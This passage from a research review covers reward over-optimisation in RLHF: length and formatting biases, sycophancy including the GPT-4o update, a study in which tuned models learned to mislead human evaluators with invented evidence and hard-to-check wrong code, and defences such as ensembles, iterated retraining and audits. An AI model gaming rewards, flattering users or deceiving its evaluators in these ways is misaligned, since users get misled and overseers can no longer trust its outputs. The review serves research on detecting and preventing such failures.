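### From the labels to the policy

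The bias starts with a small imbalance towards longer answers in the preference data. Always picking the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models trained on this data depended much more strongly on length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT reward model still matched only 61.5% of held-out labels.

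Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the rewards that a reward model gave to the two answers in each training pair, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model had not learned to tell the answers apart. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher reward. Even when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured a longer answer that the labels had rejected. Length is easy to learn from noisy labels, so it can dominate the score even when few of the labels depend on it.

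PPO then amplified the bias. The labelled WebGPT answers averaged 169 tokens and the tuned policy's averaged 230, so the policy had moved towards lengths less typical of the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues blamed this kind of drift for over-optimisation. PPO does not lengthen answers by itself, however. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and tuning against it did not make answers longer.

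### Attempts to remove the bias

The researchers tried four changes to PPO and three to the reward model's training. The table gives the mean length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard PPO as judged by the simulated annotators. A dash marks a combination with no reported result, usually because the reward did not rise during training.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
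| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaling rewards by their running mean and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtracting a length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Leaving out long answers | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balancing the preference data by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Adding pairs with an answer to the wrong prompt | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
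| Training on low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No countermeasure worked on all three datasets. Balancing, which discards pairs until the longer answer is preferred in half of them, brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, however, it also cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD a correlation of 0.62 remained. Balancing succeeded fully on Stack, where the tuned policy's answers were shorter than the supervised model's and annotators preferred them to the output of standard PPO.

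Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT shortened answers by about 100 tokens, and the shorter answers still had a 49% win rate against standard PPO. Annotators barely preferred the longer answers, so the extra text looks like padding.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a method called a product of experts. They trained two reward models together, fitting the product of their outputs to the preference labels. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns. Its input also contained random noise that obscured the meaning of the text but not its length. Because the small model already accounts for what length can predict, the main model gains little from learning it too. They then discarded the small model and tuned the policy against the main one.

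The method weakened the link between length and reward but did not remove it. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.14 for one built on Alpaca. The Pearson correlations fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15, in the same order. On one of the two test sets, the tuned Alpaca policy's answers were 15% shorter than with a standard reward model but still 14% longer than before tuning. Human annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though Shen and colleagues used only a limited number of samples.

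### Length in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it also lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The chosen answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The tuned models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

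The researchers found that DPO's implied reward had little or no correlation with length on the labelled answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the tuned policies wrote. Checking only the training data would therefore have missed most of the problem.

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the original objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives

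loss = −E log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

where |y| is the length of answer y. If the chosen answer is longer, the new term accounts for part of the preference and the pair pulls less on the policy. A pair with a shorter chosen answer pulls harder.

At the same β, the penalty shortened answers with no statistically significant change in how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred them to the dataset's chosen answers. At the same average length, the penalised models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because it sets strongly optimised models with the penalty against unpenalised ones that a β of 0.5 had kept close to the reference model. The section on DPO describes how the penalty affects the over-optimisation curve.

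### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so some of the reward for length could be deserved. Singhal and colleagues published examples of longer answers that add substance and of longer answers that add little. When asked which mixture a magnet will separate, the supervised WebGPT model chose paper and plastic cups. The tuned model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options fail. When asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the supervised model gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the tuned model spread much the same idea over a long paragraph and added that falling out of bed could hurt.

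Automatic judges are poorly suited to telling the two cases apart. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when GPT-4 compared models with 13 billion parameters, a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in its answers. Length-controlled evaluation is meant to correct for this. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's, reports both an ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one. The length-controlled rate comes from a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length, and is the win rate that model estimates if the difference were zero.

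Much of the benefit of tuning remains after correcting for answer length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports ordinary and length-controlled win rates for two models, each tuned with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Tuning raised the ordinary win rate by 7.6 to 10.6 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.5 to 7.2. In each of the eight runs, the length-controlled gain was between 56% and 73% of the ordinary gain. The share was smallest in the run with the longest answers, which were 47% longer than before tuning.

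Those figures may understate the real improvement, because the correction also discounts length that comes from useful detail. They may also overstate it, because the judge can reward other superficial features that the correction does not adjust for. People do not always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test for reward models from human votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

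### Formatting, apologies and displaced biases

Recent work has identified more features that reward models overvalue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) covers lists, technical jargon and vague claims as well as length, and reports that targeted retraining largely corrects these biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, such as the one in an opening "Sure!"

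Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned the pattern and kept apologising until the training run collapsed. They present this as a single illustrated case and do not report how often the policy apologised or how much reward it gained. Unlike extra length, an apology adds no information to most answers, so it is harder to defend as a sign of quality.

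The length bias has also reversed in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, and one of them dropped from 81% with concise solutions to 56% with verbose ones. A fixed length penalty would make these models more likely to score verbose correct solutions too low.

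A correction that seems to remove length bias may still fail during tuning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When they pooled answers to all prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them were more biased than before the adjustment. Best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to a single prompt, so this remaining bias affects which answer it selects.

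In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tuned a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. It also raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Tuning without the penalty changed neither, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady throughout. The researchers attribute the damage to the penalty discouraging hedging, so that the model gains reward by sounding certain instead. The four repeated runs at each setting are good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, but they do not show that this explanation is the right one.

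Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that replaces it with another, even if the true rewards are known. In their construction, one corrected reward model gets the same benchmark results in four cases, but whether tuning succeeds depends on the reference model. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a replacement. They recommend tuning at least two reference models against the corrected reward, then checking the new answers for changes in accuracy, length, confidence and flattery.

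## Winning approval without being right

Developers can count extra words and apologies, but they have a harder time noticing that a model has learned to agree with users or to sound convincing, because the people judging its answers may like both. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a mistaken belief or praising poor work. In April 2025, ChatGPT became more sycophantic, at a time when it had about 500 million weekly users.

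### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's fullest account, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

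OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery under control. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from earlier that week, OpenAI had attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

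The model passed its tests before launch. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures overlap with the reward added in the update, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would do well on them whether or not its answers were better.

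Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, considered the decision the company's biggest mistake.

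OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

The company published neither the weights of its reward signals nor any curve of reward during training, so outsiders cannot tell a badly weighted reward from too much optimisation. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the user-rating reward scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer ends up 0.4 points behind. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy raises the odds of flattery by a factor of e², about 7.4. Weights that were further off could give it a lead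 of 0.4 points, which would raise the odds by the same factor under the gentler optimisation of β = 0.2, so the finished model would look the same.

Measurements from successive points in training would help distinguish the two. If the answers improved at first and then got worse, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by stopping earlier. If they got worse from the start, OpenAI needed different weights.

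### An experiment on misleading evaluators

OpenAI's A/B test showed which model users liked, but nobody checked whether the answers they liked were correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. They used two tasks with known answers and tuned 7-billion-parameter models with PPO.

For question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, a specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model wrote Python solutions to competition problems. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed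 the two simplest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with about that many simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers to the questions. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning. The study covered 250 questions per task.

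| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. If it had stayed exactly constant, the first two rows would mean that the whole rise in approval for programs came from incorrect ones. With the specific reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and their error rate ended above the 50% expected from guessing.

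The evaluators were as careful with the tuned model's programs as with the original's. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the tuned model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In one case the tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the error only in the original. On the reading task, the tuned model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less.

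Wen and colleagues also tuned models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after tuning with the flawed rewards. This control, run on 160 of the questions, is good evidence that the damage came from those rewards and not from reinforcement learning in general.

Some features of the design made the result more likely. The passage would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The researchers' summary of the training data lists only the question and the options as the model's input. If the model never saw the passage, it had more room to improve its persuasion than its accuracy, although the researchers also describe arguments that quote the passage selectively. The programming reward was a weak automatic check, not a learned preference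 reward. With only ten evaluators, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Even so, the finding exposes a weakness in the usual way of measuring over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues could detect the decline in their summaries because labelers noticed it. If tuning makes errors harder to notice, human ratings can keep rising while the answers get no better, and a developer who uses those ratings as the gold reward will see only improvement.

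### Why preference rewards favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

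The researchers then tested Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison exaggerates the bias, since the endorsements were the best of 4,096 samples and the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

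Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But best-of-n sampling from another model reduced how often responses repeated such mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same reward can push in both directions. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the average over those that do not. From the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of agreement changes by

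p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate m₁, so tuning can increase sycophancy even when corrections have the higher average reward. The factor p(1 − p) also limits the change for a model that almost never agrees. If every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher and β is 0.1, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 54%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%.

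Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts, so its overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. A PPO-tuned model was more sycophantic than its supervised version across the full set.

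Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the conjecture, if true, would help explain why adding those ratings had such an effect.

### Sycophancy before preference tuning

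Preference tuning is not the only source of sycophancy, and in some models it may be a minor one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores, in percent, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning.

| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
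|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The score rose more in a later stage of OLMo 3's training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after which the model sided with users' opinions 93.5% of the time. All three model families used DPO or a similar direct loss for preference tuning, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning on user ratings.

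Different forms of sycophancy may begin at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, even models that had only been pretrained deferred to it, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when the user merely objected to an answer they had already given, these models largely kept it. Every later version gave way to objections more often than the pretrained model it came from, even when the two had been equally certain at first. Since this was already true after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning cannot be the sole cause.

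Yang and colleagues found, on the contrary, that pretrained models dropped correct answers more often than the same models after supervised fine-tuning. Their test used increasingly elaborate arguments written by GPT-5.5, and another model judged the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no supporting argument and measured the probabilities of the answer letters. Pretrained models are not trained for conversation, so their behaviour in one is unusually sensitive to the set-up.

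### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI later traced a much less harmful habit to a specific reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often, and mentions of "goblin" rose 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of the goblin mentions but only 2.5% of responses. It produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

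According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company found that one reward signal used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to otherwise similar answers without them. This is more direct evidence of a cause than OpenAI gave for the GPT-4o update, where it described several changes that may have acted together.

The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI warned that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk, especially when developers reuse a model's answers for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data. Sycophancy could spread the same way, so some of what Yang and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning may have come from the preference tuning of other models.

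OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company addressed the problem by retiring the personality in March 2026, removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it.

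## Three defences put to the test

OpenAI could address ChatGPT's goblin habit because it had identified the reward signal that caused it. Developers seldom know in advance what a reward model gets wrong, so they also need defences against unidentified errors. They can combine the scores of several reward models, retrain the reward model on the tuned policy's answers, or train the policy conservatively on fixed data before it optimises a learned reward.

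### Several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds agree about most ordinary answers but often disagree about unusual ones. A developer can treat the disagreement as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, Rₖ from k reward models:

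mean = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k

worst case = min(R₁, …, Rₖ)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the formulas to invented scores from three models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted | Gold reward |
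|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Unusual and better | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| Exploits a flaw in model 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| Exploits a flaw in all three | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 0.5 |

The mean puts the answer that exploits model 3 above the plain correct one, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reverse that order. The worst case also puts the plain answer above the better, unusual one, so a cautious method can rank some good answers too low. All three methods give the top score to the answer that exploits a common flaw, since the models' scores for it barely differ.

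Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-standard experiment with open models, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at least that often. Each ensemble had five reward models, which were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

In best-of-n sampling with reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Optimising against the ensemble's worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score produced no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence, but optimising against the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

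PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A policy tuned against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to achieve the same, and this lowered its gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance among the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimised the mean, but by only about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score. This may explain why more cautious scoring helped, since a policy rewarded by the mean seems to learn to give answers that one model overrates. Four models worked about as well as five, but three were noticeably worse.

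### Errors that every model shares

The synthetic design favoured ensembles. The gold model supplied the labels and the added noise was random, so the labels contained no consistent bias, relative to the gold standard, for all five reward models to learn. Human labels do contain such biases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human comparisons of assistant replies and of Reddit summaries, and on a third task in which the reward model checks whether a news article supports its summary.

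They also varied how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 replies or summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time.

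Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed therefore misses errors that an ensemble of separately pretrained models can catch. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the same problem affects Anthropic's split-data test. Both reward models in that test came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate the over-optimisation.

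Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero point, so a minimum or median across models is meaningful only if their scores share the same zero. The researchers therefore added a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

In best-of-n selection with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the supervised model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining seeds. Under PPO, a larger reward model's score still fell in some runs while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Ratings from PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, showed more over-optimisation than the larger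 reward model's scores did.

Some reward hacks survived even with separately pretrained models, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the preference data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected replies were in list format, but after tuning, roughly 50% of the model's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of an error.

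Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles measure uncertainty, which they do well for close calls but underestimate far from the training data. Tuning moves the policy into that region, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Increasing λ does not help there because the variance is small.

An ensemble multiplies the memory and computation needed to score answers, and pretraining each member separately requires far more computation. To reduce these demands, members can share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it matched a full ensemble of three under PPO. The review of related work in *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that ensembles resist reward hacking better when each member has its own small set of added weights throughout the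 network than when only the output layers differ. However, sharing parameters probably makes the members' errors more alike.

### Retraining on the tuned policy's answers

Tuning can lead the policy to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In iterated preference tuning, labelers compare answers from the latest policy, and developers use these comparisons to retrain the reward model before tuning the policy again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic adopted this approach because their reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to score them reliably.

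Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed over-optimisation through four rounds of retraining. A gold model of 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. Most setups ran with eight random seeds. The researchers compared several options for each of three decisions:

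| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward | Newest model; mean or worst case of all rounds' models; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | Supervised model; previous round's tuned policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and tuned policies |

Over-optimisation diminished over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL with all three ways of handling the data, as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again at high KL.

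Pooling all the data worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as the others, so part of its advantage came from quantity. A fixed-size sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone. But the newest data did much better than the same number of comparisons from the first round, which suggests that fresh answers also help. The first round was a weak baseline, though, because its 1,000 comparisons were fewer than Gao and colleagues had found necessary for a useful proxy.

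Combining the reward models from different rounds helped little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, using their mean or worst-case score gave results close to those from pooling the data. These ensembles differed from those of Coste and colleagues because each member was trained on a different policy's answers.

The choice of starting policy made a large difference. When each round continued from the previous tuned policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to recover to the policy's shrinking variety. Runs that started from blended policies improved steadily on average, but the worst-affected ones did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, though it discards the progress from earlier rounds.

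Iteration also requires new labels every round, and with pooled data the compute needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. New comparisons can correct errors that come from missing data, but not errors that the labellers make, such as approving the persuasive wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues could not reveal this limit, because the same gold model labelled the answers and judged the results.

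### The missing steering term

A tuned policy also influences the next reward model, because its answers become that model's training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that standard algorithms ignore this influence and that ignoring it can make iteration fail.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. After retraining on the policy's answers, the reward model settles at φ*(θ), which depends on the policy. If J is the policy's objective, its full gradient has two parts:

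dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

PPO follows only ∂J/∂θ, as though the reward model would never change. The omitted part is the steering term, which measures how a change in the policy would alter its future rewards by altering the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues prove that following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary tuning with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

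I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when answer y gets slightly more weight in that model's training data. The vector g is the gradient of the average reward for the policy's answers with respect to those parameters. The inner product of I(y) and g estimates how giving y more weight would change that average reward.

A simpler version considers only how training on an answer y changes y's own reward. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error against the true utility U, the correction becomes −(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖². Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 5 and a true utility of 3, and the squared length of the gradient is 1. The correction is then −2, which lowers the reward to the true utility of 3. An underrated answer gets a bonus instead. Optimising the corrected reward therefore discounts gains that the next retraining of the reward model would remove.

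Without the correction, the policy moves towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Retraining may fix that error, but by then the policy has moved and can exploit errors elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. In their simplest simulation, an answer is a list of 50 numbers, of which only three affect its true utility. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent the true utility, which has a single peak. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy increasingly exploited the irrelevant numbers and its true utility fell, while the corrected policy ended near the peak.

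Further simulations show that the collapse depends on the setup. With a small neural network as the reward model and only the 50 latest samples as training data, standard iteration stayed far from the best answer. Using a larger network or keeping all earlier data mostly avoided the problem. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' findings on pooling data and larger reward models. Their worst configuration also combined limited data with a policy carried over from the previous round, though they attributed its poor results to lost variety rather than a missing gradient term.

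The full steering term gives a bonus to any answer that makes the next reward model score the policy higher, whether or not the higher score is deserved. A policy that followed it could therefore also gain by making its future reward model less accurate. The simpler correction omits most of this incentive. The proofs assume that the reward model's loss has a single minimum with upward curvature everywhere, but this assumption failed at all 81 points where the researchers checked it in the neural-network simulation.

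The evidence from language models is thinner. Gauthier and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 500 prompts, once with each method. The language model Qwen3.5-9B compared the results on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the corrected policy beat the standard one 63.2% of the time. That version used the simulated preferences to choose which answers to train on, information the standard method did not have at that step. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 54.6%, with ties on 374 questions.

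The simulated preferences also came from a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and favoured text to which that copy assigned high probability. The true utility in this experiment therefore rewarded staying close to the starting point. A higher win rate over standard iteration does not show that standard iteration had collapsed.

### Auditing during training

A developer can check some answers against the gold standard during training, instead of waiting for the next round, and penalise the policy for bad ones. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests such audits on Qwen models. The expected penalty is the chance of an audit multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a 20% chance of losing 5 points and a 5% chance of losing 20 both give an expected penalty of 1 point. When the expected penalty was held fixed, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with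 large ones, perhaps because they give reinforcement learning a steadier signal.

Targeted audits had no clear advantage over random ones. Both raised the win rate by just under 0.3 percentage points per thousand audits. One targeted scheme reached a win rate of 73.1%, while randomly auditing 20% of answers reached 71.4% with 2.4 times as many gold-model calls. But the targeted scheme beat random audits of 5% of answers by only 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.0 to 5.3. The policy did not learn to avoid the targeted audits on any large scale, and their frequency rose during training.

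In the experiment, an audit is another call to the gold model. In practice, it would be a careful expert check, which few developers could afford for 5% of all training answers. Audits can correct errors that an ensemble's members share, but not errors that the auditor also makes.

### Conservative training before online training

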